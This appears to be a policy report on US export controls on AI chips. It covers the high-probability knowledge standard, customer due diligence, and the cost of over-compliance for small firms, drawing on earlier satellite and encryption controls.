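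Both the headquarters test and the data-centre licence depend on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS infers that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. If a customer's email mentions a head office in Shenzhen, a distributor therefore cannot avoid knowledge of it by ignoring the customer's later emails.

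According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and is aimed at wilful blindness. American anti-bribery law has used the same definition of knowledge since 1988, mainly against companies that pay bribes through agents. The definition gives no percentage, so a seller who thinks there is a one in three chance that a customer has a Chinese parent can't tell from the text whether that counts as knowledge.

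BIS's general advice to exporters used to make this manageable by letting sellers rely on what customers said, with no duty to verify it, if nothing about the sale looked suspicious. BIS has moved away from that for AI chips. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard interpreted BIS's 2025 warnings about AI training as preparation for more cases based on high probability. The November 2026 rule goes further and requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters.

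Mistakes can be expensive. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum administrative fine as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison. To stop an imminent violation, BIS can also bar a company from all trade in goods subject to the EAR for up to 180 days at a time, without hearing its side first. For a distributor that sells mostly American chips, such an order could be worse than the fine.

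### Red flags

A red flag is a warning sign that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 of them for AI chips. Several fit smugglers' shell companies, but they also fit ordinary young firms. Take the Singapore start-up with two Chinese founders and engineers in Shenzhen and London:

| Fact about the start-up | Red flag | Innocent explanation |
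|---|---|---|
| It opened in 2024 | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | It didn't exist then |
| Its registered address is a law firm | The address is a legal or virtual office | It rents desks by the month |
| Only its Chinese website mentions Shenzhen | The language versions of the site differ in a suspicious way | It recruits engineers there |
| Its founders run it from two cities | The seller can't determine where the headquarters is | It has no obvious headquarters |

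None of these facts makes a licence necessary by itself. Being founded after October 2022 is the weakest of the signs. Smugglers did set up companies after the first chip controls, but genuine AI start-ups have also been founded in the four years since.

BIS also tells suppliers to check data centres more carefully if they have at least 10 megawatts of capacity for AI servers, but a much smaller data centre can now pass the licence threshold. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to pass the threshold use about 1 megawatt, excluding cooling.

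Another red flag applies if a cloud provider can't affirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. BIS wrote this red flag 18 months before it set a threshold below which data centres can serve such users without the new licence. A supplier that still uses the 2025 list will flag a data centre with a single small Chinese customer, and the data centre may drop that customer to satisfy its supplier.

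### A data centre checks a customer

Suppose a data centre in Helsinki already rents 700 H100s to an internet group from Shenzhen, and the Singapore start-up asks for another 100. If the start-up counts as Chinese, the two together probably exceed the threshold and the data centre needs a licence. If it doesn't, no licence is necessary. A check modelled on the 2025 guidance might go like this:

1. The data centre asks where the start-up and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The start-up answers "Singapore" to both.
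2. It compares the answer with the company register, the website and the managers' public profiles, and finds that the chief executive seems to live in Shenzhen.
3. It asks for a list of shareholders and traces each one to the people or companies behind it.
4. It asks who appoints the directors, who controls the votes and whether any contract gives an outsider control.
5. It screens the names and addresses against the US government's lists.
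6. It gets a signed statement of the facts and a promise to report changes.
7. It decides, and keeps the papers in case BIS asks.

The third and fourth steps follow from the November rule. BIS requires the check to cover direct and indirect "ownership or control by persons in Country Group D:5 or Macau". The licence requirement is narrower because it depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

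| What the check finds | Must the check cover it? | Does the start-up count as Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai fund owns 10 percent | Yes | Probably not |
| A founder in Shenzhen owns 15 percent | Yes | Not because of the stake, but the headquarters may be there |
| A Chinese citizen in London owns 15 percent | Probably not, since the wording refers to persons "in" those places | No |
| A Shenzhen company controls the votes by contract | Yes | Unclear |
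| A Shenzhen company owns all the shares | Yes | Yes |

The wider check makes sense because nobody can find a hidden parent company without looking at the owners, and a small stake may be the only visible sign of a larger arrangement. But once the data centre has found the Shanghai fund, it can't claim it didn't know about it, and the licence test doesn't specify how much weight to give a 10 percent stake. Its lawyers may well advise it to decline the customer.

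Lawyers were recommending similar checks before the November rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to look for Chinese headquarters by analysing a customer's "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who finally own or control it. This is a sensible but indirect test. A Singapore resident with a Chinese passport can own all of a genuinely Singaporean company, and an ownership search makes that company look more Chinese than it is.

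### What ownership data can show

Ownership databases work best for large groups that publish accounts. A search will connect Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary to the group's headquarters in Hangzhou in minutes. The databases are much less useful when a nominee holds the shares or a contract gives someone else control, because company registers don't record the nominee's instructions or most private contracts.

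Public access to the data has also worsened in some places. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that public access to registers of beneficial owners violated privacy rights, and several member states closed theirs to the public. Some Chinese data companies restricted foreign users the following year. A seller in Texas may therefore have to ask the customer for documents that the seller could once have looked up.

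The suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, would make this even harder. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* quotes BIS's explanation that a red flag in the rule creates "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties. The rule requires adding up stakes held by owners on different lists, and Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) reports that no commercial screening tool can do this. The law firm also warns that EU privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid companies from collecting some of the data.

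If a seller can't find the ownership percentages, it can apply for a licence and explain how it tried to find them. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers hoped BIS would accept an internet search from a small exporter and wondered how BIS would decide an application if it couldn't establish the ownership either.

### Why refusing can be cheaper than checking

A distributor deciding whether to sell to a customer can compare what it stands to gain and lose:

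expected gain = profit − cost of the check − (chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty)

The figures below are invented. The distributor earns $15,000 on a server that sells for $300,000. If a sale turns out to be illegal, the distributor pays the maximum fine, which is twice the value of the sale, plus $400,000 in legal costs.

| | One server, simple ownership | One server, complicated ownership | Ten servers, complicated ownership |
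|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $15,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of the check | $500 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Chance of a penalty after the check | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost of the penalty | $1 million | $1 million | $6.4 million |
| Expected penalty | $500 | $5,000 | $32,000 |
| **Expected gain** | **$14,000** | **−$15,000** | **$93,000** |

The distributor turns away the second customer even though the sale has only a 1 in 200 chance of ending in a penalty. It accepts the third, whose ownership is equally complicated, because the larger order covers the cost of the check. Suppliers therefore tend to refuse small firms with owners in several countries first. These firms can also offer suppliers less future business.

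In this example, the supplier turns away the second customer more because of the cost of checking than the fear of a fine. It would still refuse if the fine were halved, but it would accept the customer if a different definition of "headquartered" cut the cost of the check to $5,000. The start-up could also pay for the check itself, or prepare one set of documents for all its suppliers, though each supplier would still have to decide whether to trust those documents.

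The distributor leaves out the customer's losses because it doesn't bear them. A start-up that can't get a server may miss a product launch or lose an investor, which could cost it far more than the $15,000 the distributor gives up. So refusing the sale can make sense for the distributor and still be a bad result overall.

A company that makes an honest mistake is likely to be fined less than the maximum. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, paid $500,000 in 2024 for shipping about $17 million of wafers to a listed Chinese company without a licence. Its screening system missed the shipments because of a data entry error, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*. GlobalFoundries reported itself and cooperated, and its fine was about 1.5 percent of the maximum BIS could have imposed. Even so, a fine of that size could equal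 a small distributor's annual profit.

### Evidence of refused customers

There are no good public figures on how many lawful customers chip sellers have refused. A refusal rarely leaves a record, and a customer that never gets a quote may not learn why. Individual cases are easier to find. ASML broadly banned its American staff from serving Chinese customers in 2022, and engineers avoided Huawei at standards meetings. These cases show that over-compliance happens, but both involved large companies and restrictions that were new or confusing.

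Official estimates of compliance costs don't fill the gap. BIS usually estimates that submitting a licence application takes about half an hour. That may be fair for filling in the form, but it leaves out the days a company can spend finding out who owns its customer.

The better evidence comes from banking, where companies also face large penalties for serving the wrong customer. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey of banks near the Mexican border that about 80 percent had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many of those closures were probably justified, since suspicious transactions were a common reason. But about 80 percent of the banks had also limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of customer because such customers attracted closer regulatory scrutiny. Both figures had a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

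In a 2017 survey of 305 US charities working abroad, two-thirds reported trouble with banks. The survey was run by the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns on the issue. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 percent, while 10 percent had been unable to open an account and 6 percent had an account closed. Charities spending less than $500,000 a year were more likely than larger ones to report delays, higher fees and closures.

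These studies support the prediction that small customers suffer more, but their percentages don't apply to chips. A bank handles thousands of payments for a customer and earns little on each, while a server sale can be worth millions and justify a lawyer's time. Suppliers probably resemble banks most when they fill small orders or rent a few chips to a cloud customer.

### How much BIS can check

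Sellers would have less reason to be so careful if BIS rarely caught anyone. David Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that his "resources are spread thin". His office had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that 25 export control officers are stationed abroad. They cover the whole world and every kind of controlled goods, while Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects.

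The penalties are large enough to frighten companies anyway. Peters cited $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and $252 million from Applied Materials, the maximum the law allowed. He still asked Congress to consider higher limits. Large fines with a low chance of detection probably lead careful sellers to turn away doubtful customers, but do less to deter smugglers, who can use disposable shell companies and worry mainly about being found.

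BIS has asked for much more money. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes a request for $450 million for the whole bureau, which would fund 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House committee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters's figures for 2025, which show $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, give Lutnick's claim some support. But the Cadence penalty probably made up about a third of that, so the total is weak evidence of how well BIS catches small resellers.

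Mondaq's article criticises the bureau's statement for offering nothing to improve licensing, outreach or guidance. This is slightly unfair, because the request includes 38 engineers who would help with licence decisions as well as criminal cases. But the underlying complaint is sound, because more agents make a mistake more dangerous for an honest seller but no easier to avoid.

Slow licensing also encourages refusals. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20 percent below its average for 2019 to 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but she took the number of applications from BIS's annual report. A seller in doubt is supposed to ask BIS, but if the answer takes two months, a customer that needs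 one server will probably have gone elsewhere.

### Anthropic's own definition

Suppliers can also adopt restrictions that no export rule requires. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped offering its Claude models to companies controlled from places where it doesn't sell, such as China. The policy, which governs access to models rather than chips, includes any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*).

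Anthropic's stated reason is that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff abroad prefer. It also worried that subsidiaries could use Claude for military purposes or for distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers).

OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the policy could affect, and calls it the first such policy shift by an American AI company. OpenAI had already blocked its programming interface in China in 2024, but that restriction was based on customers' location. Anthropic's policy restricts companies by ownership, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that it covers their overseas operations.

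The 50 percent limit covers some companies that few people think of as Chinese. Volvo Cars, based in Gothenburg, is more than three-quarters owned by the Chinese group Geely. Under Anthropic's wording, Volvo can't use Claude even to draft a manual. The policy also bars companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places like China, and a majority stake is only one example of such control. A start-up with a Chinese investor holding 30 percent can't tell from the announcement whether it is barred, and there is no procedure for it to apply for a licence.

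The best-known effect on an overseas business involved Trae, ByteDance's programming assistant. Its international version, which a Singapore company operates, stopped offering Claude in November 2025. Programmers in other countries also lost access to Claude through Trae, though they could still buy it elsewhere. There is no public count of the other subsidiaries that lost access. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive, interviewed by the Financial Times, expected the policy to cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

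The policy didn't stop customers who hid their identity. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. An ownership test works only on customers who reveal their owners, so it was more likely to exclude a company whose owners are known, such as Volvo, than a customer using a false name.

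## What earlier export controls did to businesses they were not aimed at

The best evidence of damage to businesses that export controls were not aimed at comes from older controls on satellites and encryption software, and from research on American companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on its lists. Many published estimates of this damage also include losses that the government intended.

Suppose an American supplier sells $100 million of parts a year to a Chinese company, and BIS then lists that company. The supplier loses those sales because the control is working. If it also drops $20 million of business with other Chinese customers for fear that they might pass the parts on, the $20 million is collateral damage. An economist who looks only at the supplier's revenue will find a loss of $120 million, six times the collateral damage. A better definition of who is covered might prevent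 the $20 million loss, but the government would have to give up the control to prevent the rest.

### How satellites became munitions

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation. The Defense Department concluded that their review had very likely helped China find the fault in its rocket. Congress responded with a law that put satellites back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999.

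Exports on that list fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are much stricter than the EAR. The worry was China, but the law covered exports of satellites and their parts to every country, including Canada and France. Pierre Chao had co-chaired a 2008 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He told Congress that even a simple bolt for a satellite now counted as a munition, which the law's drafters had not intended (Chao 2009, *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao*).

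Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* explains that one such part was enough to bring a whole foreign satellite under ITAR. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space therefore developed an "ITAR-free" satellite with no controlled American parts. One attraction was a cheaper launch. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite built without American parts for the operator Eutelsat, which planned to launch it on a Chinese rocket. Chinese launches cost as much as 40 percent less than those of Western competitors.

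American parts makers lost that business mostly because the United States wanted to keep its technology off Chinese rockets, so the loss was largely intended. Other lost orders had nothing to do with China. The Space Review reports that in 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat, a Canadian operator tired of the paperwork, also chose Astrium, although Washington had no security reason to stop a Canadian company from buying a communications satellite.

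Thales later gave up the ITAR-free line, according to SpaceNews. A manufacturer cannot easily be sure that none of the thousands of parts in a satellite is on the American list.

### What satellite companies said they lost

For the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), BIS surveyed 274 American space companies and business units, and 202 replied. They blamed ITAR licensing for $2.35 billion of lost sales from 2003 to 2006. Those losses equaled about 1 percent of their total revenue and about 17 percent of their foreign sales.

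The State Department denied fewer than 1 percent of licence applications in those years, and companies mainly blamed slow processing, so most of the reported loss was probably unintended. But the loss figure comes from the companies themselves, which wanted looser rules and may have blamed licensing for contracts that competitors won on price.

Small suppliers had the heaviest burden. In 2006, complying with export controls cost companies that sold complete satellites and services 1.1 percent of their foreign sales, compared with 7.7 percent for those that made simple components and materials. A company needs someone who understands the rules whether it exports $1 million of goods or $1 billion. Still, the industry's sales grew 44 percent between 2003 and 2006, and no company in the survey reported layoffs because of export controls.

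CSIS's 2008 study, *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*, drew on the same survey, so it doesn't independently confirm the losses. Its working group included people from the industry as well as former defence and diplomatic officials. According to Chao's summary, the group found that small suppliers suffered most, and that the controls may have encouraged countries that had been happy to buy American parts to build their own space industries.

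The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later ran a much larger survey for its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). The questionnaire was mandatory, and 3,780 organisations completed it, of which 995 had used the export control system for space products. About a third of the 995 reported losing sales to foreign competitors between 2009 and 2012 because of the controls. Each chose a range for its losses, and BIS added up the low and high ends to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion. According to figures presented by Nelson, a BIS analyst, the industry's foreign sales in those years were about $22 billion, so the reported losses equalled roughly 5 to 9 percent of foreign sales.

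BIS did not ask how much of this was business with China that the government meant to stop. The answers about behaviour are more useful:

- 336 organisations had avoided exporting products that fell under ITAR.
- 201 had avoided exports under the milder EAR, and some of them confused the two sets of rules.
- 128 thought the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.
- 19 had moved production or research abroad.

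One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian maker of satellite products. The customer had said the magnets weren't controlled, but the company found the rules hard to interpret and decided not to risk it. This was over-compliance, because the sale was to a friendly country and probably needed no licence.

### Other explanations for the lost market share

Lobbyists usually cited market share. The Aerospace Industries Association's press release *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated* says the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent to 27 percent after the law passed. The Air Force Research Laboratory found much smaller declines, which varied depending on what it counted.

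| American share of | Before the 1999 change | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% |
| The same, in high geostationary orbits only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% |

The late 1990s are an unusual baseline because companies such as Iridium and Globalstar were launching dozens of small satellites into low orbits, and American manufacturers built most of them. Without the low-orbit satellites, the fall is 10 percentage points instead of 19.

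Even that fall had other possible causes. European governments invested directly in their satellite makers, and many foreign buyers preferred suppliers from their own country. American rocket companies' share of the international commercial launch market also fell, from 40 to 20 percent, mainly because competitors were cheaper. And American satellite makers had dominated the market in the early 1990s, when their exports were also on the State Department's munitions list, so the listing did not by itself make them uncompetitive, although they had fewer capable rivals then.

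In *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008) examined industry data for the Defense Department and could not make a compelling case that export controls explained the lost market share. They thought more capable foreign competitors and the industry's natural cycles fitted the data better, but warned that long licensing delays were too recent to show up clearly. Some companies, especially small parts makers, very likely lost business because of the controls, but the evidence that the controls caused most of the fall in market share is weak.

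### The return to ordinary controls

In 2013, Congress allowed the president to revise the satellite controls. Most commercial satellites and their parts moved back to the EAR on 10 November 2014, as *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* explains. Satellites with specifically military or intelligence functions stayed on the munitions list. The change removed much of the burden on everyone but the main target, China. Many exports to close allies no longer needed individual licences, while applications for China still faced a policy of denial.

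The reform came 15 years after the law, by which time European companies had established products and customers. Forecast International's *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward* cites the Aerospace Industries Association's estimate that the restrictions cost American companies $21 billion and eliminated 9,000 jobs between 1999 and 2009, but adds that European makers could compete on price and technology by the time of the reform. The $21 billion is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss companies reported in the 2007 survey.

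### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption software was also on the munitions list for most of the 1990s. The controls were meant to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications, but they covered almost every customer outside the United States and Canada, from armies to online shops.

The main test was the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all:

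```
40 bits:    2^40  = about 1.1 trillion keys
56 bits:    2^56  = about 72,000 trillion keys (65,536 times as many)
128 bits:   2^128 = about 3.4 × 10^38 keys
```

From 1992, software companies could get quick approval to export certain products with 40-bit encryption keys. Products with stronger encryption were much harder to sell abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using computers at his institute and two universities. In 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

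Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit encryption at home and one with 40-bit encryption abroad. American companies had to either maintain two versions of a product or sell everyone the weaker one. A German company, Brokat, built a business selling banks software that added strong encryption to American browsers. Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, tried in 1997 to get around the limit by selling software that a Russian company had written.

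Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption. A determined customer could therefore get strong encryption elsewhere, but the count doesn't measure how many sales American companies lost, because an available product may have hardly any buyers.

Estimates of the financial harm were unreliable. An industry group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, forecast losses of $30 billion to $60 billion by 2000, assuming that encryption would decide the sale of whole computer systems. In 1996, a National Research Council committee thought the affected market was plausibly worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but found the losses hard to estimate with any confidence.

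Intended and unintended harm are also hard to separate. If the aim was to keep strong encryption from becoming standard around the world, then a Munich bank's weak browser was partly what the US government wanted. But the same weakness exposed the bank to thieves, which did not benefit the government. Many Americans also used the export browser because it was easier to download. In 2015, 15 years after the limits ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys that the export rules had allowed.

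### How the 2000 reform narrowed the encryption rules

The government loosened the limits in stages. It moved commercial encryption to the EAR at the end of 1996 and allowed 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Banks, insurers and some other customers had meanwhile gained access to stronger products.

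In January 2000 BIS replaced most of the key-length limits with tests of product and customer:

| Product | Private customers abroad | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, such as a web browser | No licence after one technical review | No licence after one technical review |
| Other, such as high-capacity network equipment | No licence after one technical review | Licence |

Countries that were under embargo or accused by the United States of supporting terrorism remained excluded. That October, BIS also dropped the licence requirement for governments in the European Union and eight other countries.

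The new rules were much easier for sellers to apply. Once BIS had reviewed a browser, its maker could sell millions of copies without investigating each buyer. Only sellers of the more sensitive products had to check whether a customer was a government body, which is usually easier to determine than where a private company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### American suppliers to listed Chinese companies

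The satellite and encryption figures rely heavily on what companies said about themselves. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) used share prices, company accounts and bank records instead. It collected the names of 732 Chinese companies and institutions from three BIS lists: the Entity List, the military end-user list, and the milder Unverified List of parties that BIS has been unable to check. It then used a commercial database of business relationships to find their American suppliers.

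For share prices they ran an event study of 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. From trading between 150 and 50 days before each listing, they estimated how the supplier's shares normally moved with the market. They then compared the actual return with the predicted one:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's shares did 2.5 percent worse than predicted, a loss of $857 million. Multiplying that loss by the number of suppliers gives the paper's headline figure of about $130 billion.

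A 2.5 percent fall worth $857 million implies an average company value of about $34 billion, so very large companies account for much of the total. With the same percentage fall, a supplier worth $1 billion would have lost about $25 million. Results also varied widely. In a quarter of cases, the shares beat the prediction by at least 2.4 percent.

To measure the longer-term effects, Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

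| Measure | Change at affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No clear change |
| Fixed-term bank loans | Down about 47% |

Banks also charged these suppliers higher interest and lent to them for shorter periods. The fall in profit is less statistically certain than the falls in revenue and employment. The researchers left out 17 suppliers whose shares had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. Leaving them out could make the average loss look larger, though they report similar but less precise results with those suppliers included.

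The paper calls all of this collateral damage, but much of it is lost sales to the listed company, which the controls were meant to stop. Share prices also reflect investors' fears of further controls or Chinese retaliation, and the $130 billion figure does not separate the effect of those fears from that of lost orders.

The customer data are better for that purpose. After a listing, affected suppliers ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than comparable companies did. They also formed fewer new ones. The paper reports a fall of 60 to 68 percent, but its coefficients imply 38 to 41 percent, because the formula it describes gives a smaller percentage for a negative coefficient than for a positive one of the same size. Either way, this is direct evidence that restrictions on one company led others to lose suppliers. However, affected suppliers ended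 an average of only about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years. Some of those customers may also have been fronts for listed companies, in which case suppliers were right to drop them.

The suppliers didn't make up the difference elsewhere. Over three years they did not gain a significant number of American customers, and the share of their customers in allied countries did not rise.

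### Who took the business

Revenue rose by about 14 to 17 percent among the listed Chinese companies' existing suppliers in allied countries, according to Crosignani and colleagues, but those suppliers' profits didn't clearly change. Across all non-American suppliers, the rise in revenue was much smaller and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for company size. The listed companies also formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers.

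Makers of chipmaking equipment have complained for years about the effects of export controls. In Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024), the consultant Paul Triolo argues that the chip controls hurt American toolmakers most because foreign competitors faced looser controls and took their market share in China. This is one consultant's opinion, but it is consistent with the revenue figures for suppliers in allied countries.

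Suppliers outside the United States can't always replace American ones. In 2007 BIS tightened controls on certain goods for military use in China. The same policy created the standing permission that Samsung and SK Hynix later held for their Chinese plants. Affected Chinese companies imported about 90 percent less of the controlled goods from the United States and about 55 percent less from the world as a whole. They also raised their research spending by about half. American suppliers lost sales, but China lost access to much of what it had been buying, which was the purpose of the rule.

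None of these figures covers businesses further along the supply chain. The carmakers that ran short of chips in the Nexperia dispute, for example, would not appear in a study of American suppliers to listed companies.

### What carries over to AI chips

A satellite maker that lost an order in 2003 might have had an idle factory for months. When demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can usually sell a refused customer's chips to the next one in the queue. What a refusal costs the seller is roughly:

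loss = profit on the refused sale − profit on the replacement sale

If both customers would have paid the same price, the loss is close to zero. The supplier studies are therefore a poor guide to what Nvidia loses by refusing a small firm with complicated ownership. They are more relevant to products with buyers in only one market. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China. After the US government began to require a licence for it, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in spring 2025, mostly for unsold stock and orders of the chip. That cost was intended, because the government meant to stop those sales.

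A customer refused AI chips is in a worse position than a satellite buyer was under earlier controls. Arabsat could buy from Astrium instead, and a German bank could buy from Brokat. A Singapore start-up that can't get an H100 may find that other suitable chips fall under the same rules or have sold out. It can try to rent computing power, but a cloud provider may have the same doubts about its headquarters. In a shortage, buyers therefore bear more of the unintended harm, which estimates based on American sellers' revenue won't include.

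Avoiding American technology is also much harder with AI chips than with satellites or encryption software. Thales could try to build a satellite without controlled American parts, and a small team anywhere could write encryption software. But the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all AI chips, even if a company in Taiwan or Europe designed them. Huawei is the main alternative, but in 2025 it probably had few chips to spare for buyers outside China.

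AI chip and cloud rules probably also make companies reluctant to deal with doubtful customers, since that reluctance comes from penalties and unclear rules rather than from anything specific to satellites. They probably also burden small companies, such as a server reseller with ten employees, more than large ones.

The shortage may not last. If it ends, Nvidia will lose revenue by refusing customers, and those customers will have more sellers to choose from. European manufacturers took years to raise their share of commercial communications satellites, from 9 percent in the mid-1990s to 23 percent in 2002–2006, so a few years of weak sales for foreign AI chips would not prove that buyers had stopped looking for an alternative.

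## Choosing between broad and narrow definitions

When BIS decides how broadly to define the companies a rule covers, it has to weigh how much computing power the rule would miss, how much business harmless companies would lose, and how much it would cost to check customers.

### A formula for the trade-off

total cost = harm from computing power the rule misses + losses of harmless companies it covers + cost of checking

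In an example with invented figures, chip suppliers have 1,000 customers outside China, and ten of them are buying for Chinese AI developers that the rules are meant to stop. The broad rule covers any company with a manager, founder or large investor in China. The narrow rule covers only named companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risky customers missed | 2 | 6 |
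| Harmless customers covered | 150 | 10 |
| Loss to each harmless customer covered | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of checking each of the 1,000 customers | $5,000 | $1,000 |

If *h* is the harm from each missed customer, the totals in millions of dollars are:

```
Broad:    2h + (150 × 0.4) + (1,000 × 0.005) = 2h + 65
Narrow:   6h + (10 × 0.4)  + (1,000 × 0.001) = 6h + 5

Equal when 4h = 60, so h = 15
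```

The broad rule is better if each missed customer does more than $15 million of harm. At $50 million of harm each, the broad rule costs $165 million and the narrow rule costs $305 million. At $5 million each, the broad rule costs $75 million and the narrow rule costs $35 million.

The term *h* is the harm from the extra computing power, and nobody can measure it well. It is lower if the developer could have got the same power from Huawei or another data centre, and far higher if a customer diverts ten thousand chips rather than a single server. The formula also leaves out retaliation, which doesn't rise in proportion to the number of companies covered. In the Nexperia dispute, covering one Dutch company may have helped set off a chip shortage that stopped a car plant in Mexico.

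Suppliers can also turn a narrow rule into a broad one. The remote access rule lets a data centre rent up to 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies without the new licence. A week after it took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips had reportedly told neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, that they would supply no chips if any would be rented to Chinese customers. Nvidia itself had allowed up to half of a neocloud's chips to go to such customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The report relies on two unnamed sources, so it doesn't show how common the condition is. Where sellers do impose it, even the Milan clothing branch can't rent its one server. BIS should therefore count the customers that suppliers are likely to refuse, which may be many more than the rule covers.

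### Four firms, every test

These four firms are also invented:

- Merlion Labs is a Singapore company that trains language models. Its Chinese founders divide their time between Singapore and Beijing, where most of its engineers work. Its investors are American.
- Prairie Software has its headquarters in Chicago and a team of 50 in Shanghai.
- Ipoh Games is a small Malaysian studio. A Chinese toy group that is on no US list owns 55 percent, and the Malaysian founders own the rest.
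- Harbour Compute is a Singapore shell company. A Singaporean owns all the shares, but contracts give control to a Chinese AI developer on the Entity List.

In the table, "yes" means that a supplier needs a licence or, in the row on renting, that the chips count towards the data centre's limit. None of the four runs a recommender system, so that exemption doesn't apply to them.

| Test | Merlion Labs | Prairie Software | Ipoh Games | Harbour Compute |
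|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location: chips sent to China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location: chips sent to Singapore or Malaysia | Yes | No, with reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Headquarters: chips sent to Japan | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, if the seller knows who runs it |
| Named list | No | No | No | No, until BIS finds it |
| Ownership: the Affiliates Rule, if it returns | No | No | No | No |
| Quantity and use: renting chips | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
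| People: Chinese engineers running programs on the chips | No | No | No | No |

Neither the named list nor the Affiliates Rule covers Harbour Compute, though both should. BIS has listed the developer but not Harbour, its shell company. The Affiliates Rule is based on share ownership, and the developer owns no shares in Harbour. A seller would still break the law by supplying Harbour while knowing it was a front.

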